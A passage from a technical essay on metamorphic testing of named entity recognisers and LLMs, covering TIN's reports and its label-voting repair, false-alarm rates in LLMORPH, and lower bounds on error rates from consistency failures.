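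| Flair (OntoNotes) | 41/50 | 45/50 | 45/50 | 39/50 | 85.0% |
| Azure | 45/50 | 46/50 | 49/50 | 46/50 | 93.0% |
| AWS | 48/50 | 48/50 | 45/48 | 44/50 | 93.4% |

When the reports for all four recognisers are pooled, tests using questions had the highest precision (93.5%) and tests using shuffled names had the lowest (84.5%). Precision here is the share of reported errors that were real, not how often a recogniser failed. A recogniser that failed one test in ten and another that failed one in a thousand could both have a report precision of 90%.

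Two people inspected the reports separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed a report if the recogniser had made an error in at least one of the two sentences. This rule is generous, because a long news sentence may contain six names and an error on any of them confirms the report, even if it does not involve the name whose label changed. They counted a report as a false alarm if the only error was in a variant that was ungrammatical or hard to understand. This rule is strict and makes the results more credible.

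Yu and colleagues also compared TIN with two adversarial attack methods, BERT-Attack and Clare, on the test sentences of CoNLL03. An adversarial attack looks for a small change to a text that makes a model's output wrong, and both methods need the correct labels to do this. TIN's reports were right in 171 of 178 cases (96.1%), compared with 12 of 50 (24%) for BERT-Attack and 14 of 50 (28%) for Clare. Yu and colleagues describe the recogniser in the text as a version of BERT trained on CoNLL03 but list it in the table as the Flair model, so it is unclear which one they tested.

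The gap is far too large to be due to sampling, but the methods have different aims. An attack keeps changing words until the output changes, and may produce a sentence with a different correct answer or none at all. TIN makes one modest change, checks the quality of the new sentence and accepts whatever output the recogniser gives, so we would expect a smaller share of its reports to be false. The comparison does not show which method finds more errors overall.

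To see what kinds of errors TIN finds, Yu and colleagues classified 468 of them:

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | 34% | Azure labels "Mekelle", a city in Ethiopia, as a person |
| Wrong boundaries | 29% | AWS splits "Project Stratum" into two names |
| Label on something that is not a name | 20% | Flair (OntoNotes) labels "halfway" as a number |
| Missed name | 17% | Flair (CoNLL03) overlooks "ESA", the abbreviation of an association |

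In nearly two-thirds of cases, the recogniser found at least part of the name but got its category or extent wrong. How much this matters depends on the use. For a program that blacks out names in court documents, a wrong category is much less serious than a missed name.

### Correcting a label by vote

A violation shows that two labels disagree, but not which one is wrong. TIN tries to identify the wrong label by putting other names in the same place. It relies on the assumption behind same-type substitution, that similar names in the same context should get the same label.

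TIN first makes a list of suspicious entities, names that occur in both sentences and have different labels there. It then takes each of the two sentences in turn. It hides one word of the suspicious name at a time, or a fragment of a word if BERT splits the word up, and has BERT propose replacements. A candidate has to pass three checks:

- It must have the same format as the original, for instance a capital first letter.
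- BERT's raw score for it, which measures how well it fits the gap, must be at least 5.5.
- Its cosine similarity to the original name must be at least 0.45.

TIN runs the recogniser on the sentence with each remaining candidate and adds up the results as a weighted vote. If p is BERT's score for a candidate and sim is its similarity to the original name, its label receives

F = c · p · exp(2.5 · sim)

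The factor c is 1 if TIN replaced a whole word and the recogniser gave the new name a category. It is 0.5 if TIN replaced only a fragment of a word, 0.2 if the recogniser did not label the new name, and 0.1 if both apply. The corrected label is the category with the highest total, which can be "not a name".

The exponential gives similar names moderately more weight. If BERT scores them equally, a candidate with a similarity of 1 counts about four times as much as one that only just passes, since exp(2.5 × 0.55) ≈ 4. The factor of 0.2 has a larger effect, since it takes more than five unlabelled candidates to outweigh one labelled candidate if everything else is equal. The factor is presumably there because BERT often fills a gap with an ordinary word, which a recogniser rightly leaves unlabelled.

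In the paper's example, a recogniser labels "BBC News" as a location in the sentence "BBC News is an operational business division of the BBC." BERT's suggestions lead to the substitutes "CNN News", "Fox News", "BBC Newspaper" and "BBC company", and TIN discards "BBC company". The recogniser labels "CNN News" and "Fox News" as organisations and "BBC Newspaper" as a miscellaneous name. Organisation scores 0.7 and miscellaneous 0.3, so TIN changes the label of "BBC News" to organisation. These scores must be shares of the vote, since the formula and thresholds cannot produce totals that small.

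TIN votes on each name separately, so the corrected names can overlap. In a sentence about Cricket South Africa, the sport's governing body in the country, it labelled both "Cricket South Africa" and "South Africa". It kept the longer name, which scored 0.911 against 0.503. Keeping only one of the overlapping names suits recognisers that allow each word to belong to only one name, but other labelling standards let one name sit inside another. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses two datasets of this kind, and in one of them a protein's name is part of the name of the DNA site it binds to. Under such a standard, TIN's rule would delete correct labels.

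Yu and colleagues checked 3,828 labels of suspicious entities before and after the vote.

| Recogniser | Wrong before | Errors corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (CoNLL03) | 356 of 690 | 192 (53.9%) | 48 (14.4%) | 212 |
| Flair (OntoNotes) | 549 of 1,149 | 264 (48.1%) | 117 (19.5%) | 402 |
| AWS | 498 of 1,017 | 275 (55.2%) | 63 (12.1%) | 286 |
| Azure | 474 of 972 | 325 (68.6%) | 85 (17.1%) | 234 |

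TIN corrected 1,056 of the 1,877 errors but made 313 correct labels wrong, leaving 1,134 errors. The share of wrong labels fell from 49% to 30%. A starting share of about half is expected, because when a recogniser gives one name two different labels, usually one of them is right. Choosing between the two at random would leave about half wrong, so the substitute names add information.

The term "repair" is slightly overstated, since TIN changes the recogniser's output but not the model itself. To benefit in daily use, an operator would have to generate variants of every incoming sentence and run the recogniser on all of them. The vote also takes place only after a violation, so TIN does not correct a name that the recogniser gives the same wrong label in the original and all the variants.

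### When the majority is wrong

The vote relies on the context determining the type of name. "Madison was quiet when the reporters arrived" could be about a person or the city in Wisconsin. If BERT's substitutes are mostly first names, the recogniser may correctly label them all as people, and TIN will then turn a correct "location" label into an error. In such a sentence, the vote selects the type of name that BERT predicts is most likely, and the name the writer used has little influence.

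Taking a majority vote also assumes that the recogniser labels most of the substitutes correctly and that its errors are fairly independent. If five substitutes count equally, errors are independent and each label has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the probability that most of the labels are correct is 0.94. If each label has only a 0.4 probability of being correct, the vote is right with a probability of 0.32, which is worse than using a single label.

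Independence is doubtful for two reasons. The substitutes all appear in the same sentence, so if a phrase such as "traces of" biases the recogniser towards labelling the next words as a substance, it will affect all of them. And TIN replaces only one word of a name at a time, so the candidates for a longer name share most of its words. If the word "Washington" makes the recogniser label "Washington Irving" as a place, every candidate that TIN makes by replacing "Irving" will still contain "Washington".

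In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on how often the name, rather than the sentence, causes the error. They studied programs that look for personal details such as names, dates and addresses in medical and other texts. In 335 cases, a program had found the original detail but missed a made-up one of the same type in the same place. When they put a different made-up detail there, the program found it in 71% of cases, which is encouraging for TIN's method. In the other 29%, the program missed both, so the cause was more likely the context or the program itself, and a vote would be less likely to help. A rule-based program found the second made-up detail in 80% of its cases, but an LLM, Qwen 3.5 9B, found it in only 60%. Voting may therefore work less well for the LLMs that people now use for this task.

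### A recogniser for lawsuits

TIN's relations suit almost any recogniser, but a team testing only one can also use what it knows about what that recogniser is used for. In *Metamorphic testing of named entity recognition systems*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested Litigant, a recogniser that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group uses in its business. They found real bugs without labelled data and investigated the causes of several of the failures.

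According to Yu and colleagues, the study used two relations that depend on Litigant's particular features. One involves the roles of two companies as plaintiff and defendant. For example, if "Siemens sued Bosch" becomes "Bosch sued Siemens", the labels "plaintiff" and "defendant" should swap. A system that always labelled the first company as the plaintiff would pass this test, so the tester would also need a sentence such as "Bosch was sued by Siemens".

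The other relation extends a parent company's name to that of a subsidiary. If "Bosch" becomes "Bosch Rexroth", the recogniser should mark the whole new name. If it marks only "Bosch", it has made a boundary error and, in a lawsuit, identified the wrong company. This relation changes only the name in the sentence, the reverse of most of TIN's tests. Yu and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it works only for Litigant. Still, relations built around one product can expose errors that matter to its users and that a general tool would miss.

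### Language models as recognisers

The recognisers that TIN tested label each word. LLMs generate their answer as text, and fine-tuned LLMs now perform about as well. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight LLMs with three to nine billion parameters on standard datasets. On CoNLL03, the best LLM reached an F1 of 93.85, against 93.64 for the best older recogniser in their comparison. On OntoNotes, the best LLM reached 91.28, against 92.07.

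A tester has to convert the LLM's text into labels before comparing them, and the output format affects the result. The models' average F1 on CoNLL03 was 93.6 when they repeated the sentence with brackets around the names, but 61.6 when they had to give the position of each name's first and last character. This is a particular problem for name replacement, because a longer name shifts the position of everything after it. A model that counts badly could violate the relation even if it identified every name correctly. A plain list of names for each category avoids the counting, but doesn't show which mention of a name each label refers to.

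General tools for testing LLMs now exist, such as the one that Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe in *LLMORPH*. Researchers who study LLMs as named entity recognisers have mostly used texts in which they already know where the names are, so they can measure accuracy as well as consistency.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) kept the name the same and varied the context, as TIN does. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Adomite", for example, is a surname, and adamite is a mineral. They put each name into five short texts and had 12 LLMs look for personal information. They scored a detection as 1 and a miss as 0, and defined a name's consistency as 1 minus the sample variance of its five results. A name that a model detects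 in all five texts, or misses in all five, scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.8, and a three-to-two split scores 0.7.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent on at least 10% of the names in each group. On common American first names, all systems were consistent in about 95% of cases or more. A name that a model misses in all five texts also gets a perfect consistency score, so Pham and colleagues report recall too. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the unusual names and 99.6% of the common ones. One of Flair's older recognisers found 83% of the unusual names, a higher share than nine of the 12 LLMs found.

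It is less clear that each inconsistency is a reading error. Pham and colleagues deliberately wrote texts that would suit either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of" Adomite at a work site. When they showed 204 people texts with names that LLMs often got wrong, the people recognised only 66% of the names as names of persons. TIN's relation would not be justified here, because the context does not determine the type of name. "Person" is the right answer because no mineral called Adomite exists, and a reader has to know that. The results are good evidence that LLMs guess from spelling when the context is ambiguous, which is a serious weakness in a privacy tool even if human readers share it.

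In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested changes to both names and contexts, so their effects can be compared. They made 17 kinds of small change to Wikipedia sentences, with about 100 sentences for each kind, and had people check the changed sentences. They computed an F1 for each sentence before and after the change and averaged the absolute difference over eight models, including BERT, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Replacing names with ones from less represented regions of the world shifted F1 by 25.8 points, more than twice as much as any other change. Swapping two entities within a sentence, the closest equivalent of TIN's shuffle, shifted it by 9.3 points, and replacing words with related ones shifted it by 6.5.

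If this holds more widely, tests that keep the names and vary the context, as most of TIN's do, miss the change that affects recognisers most. Two details weaken that conclusion. The regional test also replaced some ordinary nouns with local terms, so the names are not the only difference. In most cases the new names were also easier for the models to recognise, so a shift does not necessarily mean a decline.

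Part of the shift may also be noise. DeepSeek R1's F1 moved by at least 8.2 points under every kind of change, even seemingly harmless ones. Bao and colleagues measured this kind of noise by running GPT-4o-mini three times on the same 199 documents, with settings meant to remove randomness. The model changed 4% to 5% of its decisions about whether a detail was present between runs on identical text, and 7.5% to 8.8% between the original text and the text with substitutes. So for this model, about half of the changes that a tester might attribute to the new name could have happened without it. An older word-labelling model in the same study gave identical results every time, so the problem does not affect every recogniser.

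Bao and colleagues tested 11 programs, nine of them LLMs, on 5,273 personal details that a commercial service had replaced with made-up ones. The overall effect was small. When marking at least one character of a detail counted as finding it, the share that the programs found fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. When exact boundaries and the right type were required, the share fell by 2.1 percentage points. The researchers work for the company that sells the service, so they have an interest in a small effect, but they also report larger losses for some programs, up to 4 points for the LLM DeepSeek V2-Lite.

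Average recall hides most of the violations that a metamorphic test would report. If a program misses 50 names that it found before and finds 50 that it missed before, its recall stays the same despite 100 violations. The change in recall shows whether a recogniser is generally worse with new names, but a tester looking for errors to fix needs the individual violations, preferably after repeating each run to exclude those that don't recur.

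## What does a violated relation prove about the error rate?

Suppose a metamorphic relation is valid for every text in a test and each text has only one correct answer. If a system answers both the source input and the follow-up input correctly, its outputs satisfy the relation. So if the outputs violate the relation, at least one of them is wrong. But wrong outputs can also satisfy the relation.

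### A lower bound on the error rate

Let v be the failure rate, e the error rate on the source inputs and e′ the error rate on the follow-up inputs. Every violation contains at least one error, so

v ≤ e + e′

and the mean error rate, (e + e′)/2, is at least v/2. If a tester runs 1,000 pairs of hotel reviews through a sentiment system and finds 120 violations, at least 120 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong. That is an error rate of at least 6%, and nobody has had to label a review.

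The 6% applies to the source and follow-up inputs together, and all 120 errors could be in the follow-up inputs. For example, if the tester replaced ordinary names with random strings, the system could have a 12% failure rate and still make no errors on ordinary names.

The failure rate gives no matching upper bound on the error rate. A system that labels every review "positive" never breaks an invariance relation, so its failure rate is zero, but if 60% of the reviews are negative, it is wrong 60% of the time. A recogniser that marks no names also satisfies every equivariance relation, because it returns an empty list both times, and substituting a name in an empty list leaves it empty.

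### Errors that coincide

With two labels, we can work out exactly how many errors the test misses. If both outputs are wrong, they are the same wrong label, so they satisfy an invariance relation. I.e. a violation occurs only when one output is right and the other is wrong. Let b be the probability that both are wrong. The source output alone is wrong with probability e − b, and the follow-up output alone with probability e′ − b, so

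v = e + e′ − 2b

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same equation for the agreement rate of two classifiers (1 − v) in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

Suppose a two-label classifier is wrong on 20% of original inputs and 20% of substituted inputs (e = e′ = 0.2). If the errors are independent, both outputs are wrong in 4% of pairs (b = 0.04) and the relation is violated in 32% (v = 0.32), so the tester can conclude that the error rate is at least 16%. If the errors always coincide, b is 0.2 and v is 0, and the tester learns nothing about the error rate. With three or more labels, two wrong outputs can differ, so the test catches some of the pairs where both are wrong.

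It is optimistic to assume that errors on the two inputs are independent, because the inputs share nearly all their words. If the system gets a review wrong because of sarcasm, it will probably get it wrong whatever the guest's name is. The result is a consistent error, a wrong answer that stays the same across the group.

A formula by Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, makes this precise. They derived it for two classifiers trained on different data, but the algebra also works for one classifier and two names. Let eₓ be the share of names for which the system gets text x wrong. If the tester draws two names independently from the same pool, the probability of a violation on that text is 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). Averaging over all texts gives

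v = 2(e − E[eₓ²])

where E[eₓ²] is the average of eₓ². The three systems below all have an error rate of 20%:

| Where the errors are | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Every text is wrong with 20% of names | 32% |
| Half the texts are wrong with 40% of names, the rest never | 24% |
| A fifth of the texts are wrong with every name, the rest never | 0% |

A test that swaps names finds errors that depend on the name but misses those that depend only on the context. It is therefore useful for checking whether names matter, but its failure rate is a poor substitute for the system's error rate.

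The average of eₓ² can't be smaller than e², which leads to a slightly better lower bound:

e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2v)) / 2

For v = 0.32, this gives 20% instead of 16%. It holds only if there are two labels and both names are drawn at random from the same pool, so it doesn't apply when one of them is the name in the original text.

Software engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter picks the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, point out that the method relies on separately developed programs failing independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, studied 27 versions written at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the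 same input substantially more often than expected. If programs written by different people fail together, we should expect a single model's errors on two nearly identical sentences to be at least as correlated.

Metamorphic tests may miss a larger share of errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, repeatedly asked models of different sizes the same questions, with some randomness in the answers. Errors that varied between answers were much rarer in larger models, but the number of errors that stayed the same was stable or rose slightly. The study did not test name changes, but if the pattern also holds for them, failure rates will fall faster than error rates as models grow.

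### Groups with more than two names

A tester can run the same text with many names. In a valid group, all the correct outputs agree once the tester undoes the substitutions. If the largest agreeing set in a group of m outputs has c members, at most c outputs are correct, so at least m − c are wrong.

Suppose a tester substitutes ten names into "Anna was delighted with the hotel", and the system labels seven of the sentences positive, two neutral and one negative. All ten should get the same label, and at most seven do, so at least three outputs are wrong. Exactly three are wrong if the correct label is "positive", eight if it is "neutral", and nine if it is "negative". Any reader can see that the sentence is positive, but the relation only checks whether the labels match.

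The failure rate for this group depends on how the tester pairs the outputs. If the source input is one of the seven positives, three of the nine comparisons with it are violations. If it is the one negative, all nine are. Comparing every output with every other gives 23 violations in 45 pairs. Failure rates from studies that form groups differently are therefore not directly comparable. The value of m − c does not depend on the pairing.

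The sum of m − c over all groups, divided by the total number of outputs, is a lower bound on the mean error rate. When each group has two outputs, this bound is again v/2. If there are only two labels, the largest agreeing set in each group contains at least half the outputs, so the bound cannot exceed 50%, however many names the tester tries.

### Which output is wrong?

When two outputs conflict, the test gives no reason to trust the one for the source input over the other, even though a person wrote the source text. Some researchers, including Longpre and colleagues, use only source inputs that the system answered correctly. Any error must then be in the follow-up output, but selecting those inputs requires labels.

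With more names, the tester can take a majority vote, as TIN does, but the vote is much weaker evidence if errors tend to coincide. For example, a system might choose between two equally common labels and be right 84% of the time. For one text, seven names might produce one label and three the other. If errors are independent and equally likely on every text, the odds that the majority is right are (0.84/0.16)⁴, or about 760 to 1.

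Now suppose that 90% of texts are easy, and the system gets them right with 90% of names, while 10% are hard, and it gets them right with only 30% of names. Its overall accuracy is still 84%. But a seven-to-three split occurs on about 28% of hard texts and only 6% of easy ones, and on hard texts the majority is usually wrong. The odds that the majority is right in such a split therefore fall to about 2 to 1. When all ten outputs agree, they are right 99% of the time. Here, the majority is much less reliable in groups with violations, which is where the tester needs it.

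A majority should be better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, because independent errors then rarely match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some support for this, using 50 answers to each question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlation between the size of the majority and whether it was right ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 for competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and from 0.20 to 0.38 for science questions with four options.

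Ding also found that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. On the science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers matched its majority answer, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often, 48% of the time compared with 52%. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. Ding repeated the questions unchanged, but the results are still a good reason not to rank models by failure rate.

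More recent models show a similar pattern when the question does change. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) altered finance questions in ten ways, such as paraphrasing them or reordering the options, and gave them to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When a model's answers were highly consistent, its answer was wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 34% when they were less consistent. Inconsistency is a strong warning sign, but most of the errors were in the consistent group because it was much larger.

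Asking a second model helps, but its errors are not independent either. Zhang and colleagues found that both models were consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 cases, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Tan and colleagues stress that models' errors overlap little. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The two findings are compatible because an overlap can be several times higher than chance and still be small.

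### Allowing for false alarms

The lower bound assumes that every violation contains an error. If a share q of the violations are false alarms, the bound becomes

(e + e′)/2 ≥ (1 − q) · v/2

Suppose 36 of the 120 violations in the invented test of 1,000 groups are false alarms. The other 84 guarantee an error rate of at least 4.2%, down from 6%.

A tester usually estimates q by inspecting a sample. If 35 of 50 inspected violations are real errors, the estimated report precision (1 − q) is 70%, but with a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. A cautious tester would use the lower end and claim an error rate of at least 3.4%.

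If nobody has inspected the violations, the tester can use the share of groups in which the substitution may have gone wrong to limit the number of false alarms. If that share is at most 5%, at most 50 of the 120 violations are false alarms, and the other 70 or more guarantee an error rate of at least 3.5%. But Yan and colleagues' program made faulty substitutions for 13.3% of the people's names they checked. At that rate, all 120 violations could be false alarms, and the failure rate alone would prove nothing about the error rate.

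Random variation in an LLM's answers doesn't weaken the bound. Two conflicting answers can't both be right, whatever made them differ.

### How many different relations are needed?

A single relation misses many errors, but several different relations together may miss far fewer. Liu, Kuo and colleagues tested this in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), using five Java programs for tasks such as multiplying matrices and finding nearest neighbours. Students with three hours of training in metamorphic testing devised 99 valid relations. The researchers then made 4,733 copies of the programs, each with one deliberate fault, and counted how many faults the relations exposed.

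They compared this with two other ways of finding the faults. One was to run random inputs and look for crashes, which requires no oracle. The other was to compare each output with that of the correct program, which serves as a full oracle. If crashes alone reveal n₀ faults, the full oracle n₁ and the relations n, their score is

(n − n₀) / (n₁ − n₀)

A score of 0 means the relations find no more faults than checking for crashes does, and 1 means they find as many as the oracle. Only 19 of the 99 relations scored at least 0.9 on their own. On average, it took three to six randomly chosen relations to reach 0.9, depending on the program. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. Scores above 1 are possible because the relations and the oracle used partly different inputs.

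The variety of relations mattered as well as their number. Four assessors experienced in metamorphic testing grouped the relations that seemed similar to them. In 14 of the 20 combinations of program and assessor, relations from different groups found significantly more faults, and more reliably, than the same number chosen at random. These groupings were subjective, and *MUT Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) has since proposed a metric for diversity.

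Liu and colleagues' finding does not show that six relations can replace labels for a language model. They counted a fault as found after a single violation, so they measured whether a program had a bug, not how often its output was wrong. They explain why a few relations are enough with the example of a program that computes the wrong polynomial. Its output matches the right one at only a few points, so almost any check will expose it. A sentiment system that mislabels 6% of reviews is very different because it matches a perfect system on the other 94%.

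The advice to use varied relations probably carries over. A system that labels everything "positive" will pass every test that only swaps names, but it will fail when the tester changes "was delighted" to "was not delighted" and expects a different label.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Several researchers have tried to go beyond a lower bound and estimate the error rate itself without labels. This requires an assumption about how often errors coincide. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell show that three classifiers are enough if there are two labels, the errors are independent and each classifier is wrong less than half the time. If aᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which classifiers i and j agree, independence implies that

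2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

Three classifiers give three such equations with three unknown error rates. Combining them gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, if the agreement rates are a₁₂ = 0.74, a₁₃ = 0.66 and a₂₃ = 0.62, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so e₁ = 0.1. The same method gives e₂ = 0.2 and e₃ = 0.3.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell used agreement rates to estimate the error rates of classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "river". They first assumed that the classifiers' errors were independent. The classifiers used different kinds of evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the words around it, but their errors were far from independent. The estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. The researchers then dropped the assumption and looked for the error rates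 that fit all the agreement rates with as little dependence between errors as possible. With four classifiers, the new estimates were off by 0.5 points on average. On a second dataset, about brain activity, the estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

Two classifiers' errors can be dependent even if all they share is a higher error rate on the same label. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier solution for confusing independence within each label with independence overall. Suppose that half the texts are positive and that two classifiers each misclassify 40% of the positive texts, independently of each other, and none of the negative ones. Each has an overall error rate of 20%. They are both wrong on 8% of all texts, twice the 4% that overall independence would predict.

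Another approach is to train the same kind of neural network twice and use the rate at which the two disagree as the estimate. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) reports that this rate is close to the test error in practice, although in theory it could be anywhere from zero to twice the test error. In the two-label formula, v equals e only if b = e′/2, meaning that the first network also gets exactly half of the second network's errors wrong. This may be roughly true of separately trained networks, but there is no reason to expect it of one network given the same text with two different names.

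Agreement with the majority can track accuracy very closely when the majority is nearly always right. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compares how well four models identified which way symbols on eye charts were facing. Across eight combinations of model and setting, agreement with the majority answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998. One model agreed with the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was right on 97.0%, while another agreed on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%. Each model's answers also counted towards the majority, which slightly inflates the match.

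A tester could apply the three-classifier formula to names by treating one model with three different names as three classifiers. If the names come at random from the same pool, all three agreement rates are 1 − v on average, and the formula reduces to

e = (1 − √(1 − 2v)) / 2

This is the same expression as the lower bound from Madani and colleagues' formula. It equals the true error rate only if the system is equally likely to be wrong on every text. For the system that gets half the texts wrong with 40% of names, the estimate is 14%, but the true error rate is 20%. For the one that gets a fifth of the texts wrong with every name, the estimate is zero.

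## How many reported failures are false alarms?

To correct a failure rate for false alarms, somebody has to read a sample of the reported failures. Cho and colleagues did this for LLMs and found that 62% of the violations they read were real errors. That share depends heavily on how the input is changed, the task and how the test compares outputs, so testers can't assume it applies to their own tests.

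### Half a million tests on three older models

Cho and colleagues tried 36 relations on four tasks: reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, relation extraction and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). Some relations suit only one task, which left 108 combinations of relation and task. The models were the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral 8x7B. All three are far behind the models of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the findings about how tests go wrong are less dated.

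The relations had an average failure rate of 18% over about 560,000 groups, with individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The rate was 12% in reading comprehension, 17% in natural language inference, 25% in sentiment analysis and 32% in relation extraction. GPT-4 failed least often (14%) and Hermes 2 most often (21%).

Cho and colleagues ran the tests with their own tool, LLMORPH. A user gives it a model, a list of unlabelled texts, a prompt for the task and a choice of relations. It makes the follow-up inputs, runs the model and writes a file with both inputs, both outputs and the verdict. This takes two or three model calls per source input. In one example, GPT-4o was given a passage in which the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but when LLMORPH added some spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". The researchers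 count this as a real fault because they say a cirque forms glaciers and not the other way round, but glaciers do carve out cirques. "Unknown" is still the better answer, since the prompt limits the model to the passage, but the example shows that the people who confirm reports can make mistakes too.

For the manual check, they drew three violations at random from each combination of relation, task and model, which allows at most 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 reports. The paper gives the number as 967 where it describes the check and its results, but as 937 in the introduction. The LLMORPH paper and Terragni's column both repeat 937. The 967 figure is more likely to be right. It is only five short of the maximum, and a few combinations probably had fewer than three violations to draw, since two relations had failure rates that round to zero.

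This way of sampling gives a relation that fails in 1% of groups the same weight as one that fails in 80%. The 62% is therefore an average over relations, and the share of real errors among all the violations could be higher or lower. The three researchers also divided the reports among themselves, and they do not report how often two of them would have agreed.

The tool paper reports that between 0% and 70% of failures are false alarms, depending on the relation and task. Some of this spread must be due to chance. The estimate for a relation used on only one task is based on at most nine reports. If 38% of all reports were false, a sample of nine would usually contain one to six false alarms.

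### Why the false alarms occurred

The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. One relation misspells a word and requires the answer to stay the same, but the program turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A model that no longer answers "Santiago" has not clearly made a mistake. Some relations instead require a different answer, but the program changed the input too little to justify one.

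Other false alarms came from the comparison of outputs. In reading comprehension, 31% of them arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with other ways of saying that the passage gives no answer. Natural language inference had no such problem, because its three labels either match or don't. Sentiment analysis had few such false alarms, because the models gave a numerical score and LLMORPH accepts a difference of up to 0.1.

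In relation extraction, 24% of the false alarms occurred because more than one answer was right. For example, a model asked how Charles II is related to Charles I can output "son" one time and "successor" the next. The test reports this as a failure because its metamorphic relation assumes a single correct answer. A better similarity score wouldn't help, since the two words have different meanings.

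Cho and colleagues also collected the shares of false alarms that 15 earlier studies found. Most of those studies report a range because they tested several systems or kinds of change.

| Task | Studies | Lowest share of false alarms | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% | 57% |
| Question answering, with or without a passage | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Entity recognition | 1 | 2% | 20% |
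| Finding which words refer to the same entity | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2% | 8% |

The study of entity recognition, which introduced TIN, reports an overall precision of 89.5%. Cho and colleagues conclude that their results are comparable with earlier work and that LLMs do not make the problem worse. That is a generous reading, since their average of 38% is above the highest figure in 11 of the 15 studies. But the earlier researchers mostly designed a few relations for one task and tuned them, whereas Cho and colleagues applied many relations to tasks they were not designed for, using the same general prompts. The gap may reflect that choice more than anything about LLMs.

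### Relations that replace or exchange entities

Three of the 36 metamorphic relations involve entities directly. Replacing one entity with another of the same category, such as one person with another, had a failure rate of 37%, about twice the average. The other two swap entities in relation extraction, and their failure rates were 6% for symmetric relations and 80% for asymmetric ones.

Part of the 37% probably comes from the relation itself. The catalogue lists its expected output as "the same", which is right for sentiment analysis and usually for relation extraction, but wrong for reading comprehension whenever the replaced entity is the answer. If the researchers applied the relation to reading comprehension in this form, a model that answered correctly from the new passage would have failed the test.

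The two failure rates for exchanges are also uncertain. The study splits the groups by whether the source answer matched its label, and the violations in that breakdown should add up to the failure rate. They do for same-category replacement, at 37%, but for the exchanges they add up to 49% and 95%, not 6% and 80%. Both pairs of figures show far more violations for asymmetric relations. The advice that the asymmetric exchange gives few false alarms rests on at most nine inspected reports. Even if all nine were real errors, the 95% confidence interval for the report precision would start at about 66%.

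### False alarms that names cause

For many texts, changing a name is safer than misspelling a word, but the faults it introduces are harder to spot because the sentence usually remains grammatical.

A substitute organisation may have the right type and still not fit the sentence, as when the Green Party replaces Siemens. Sorting organisations into companies, clubs, charities and parties removes many such cases.

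Many names are also places, like Madison, or ordinary words. If "Hope" replaces "Anna" in "Anna faded from the conversation", the new sentence most naturally describes a loss of hope, so a more negative sentiment score is reasonable. Real people have these names, though, and excluding them from tests could hide real faults, such as a recogniser often overlooking people called Madison. It is better to keep the names and use them only in sentences that rule out the other meaning, such as "Madison said that her train was late".

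Replacing a name with one of a different gender can change who a pronoun refers to. In "Maria told Paul that she had lost the keys", "she" is Maria. In "Peter told Paul that she had lost the keys", "she" must be somebody else. If the question is who lost the keys, the expected answer changes from "Maria" to "Peter", but the correct answer is now that the person can't be identified from the text. A similar fault occurs when the new name is already in the text. Replacing Maria with Paul gives a sentence in which Paul appears to talk to himself.

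A new name can also contradict facts the model learned in training, as in the altered passage about the First World War. LLMORPH's prompt for reading comprehension restricts the model to the passage, so an answer based on its training instead counts as a failure.

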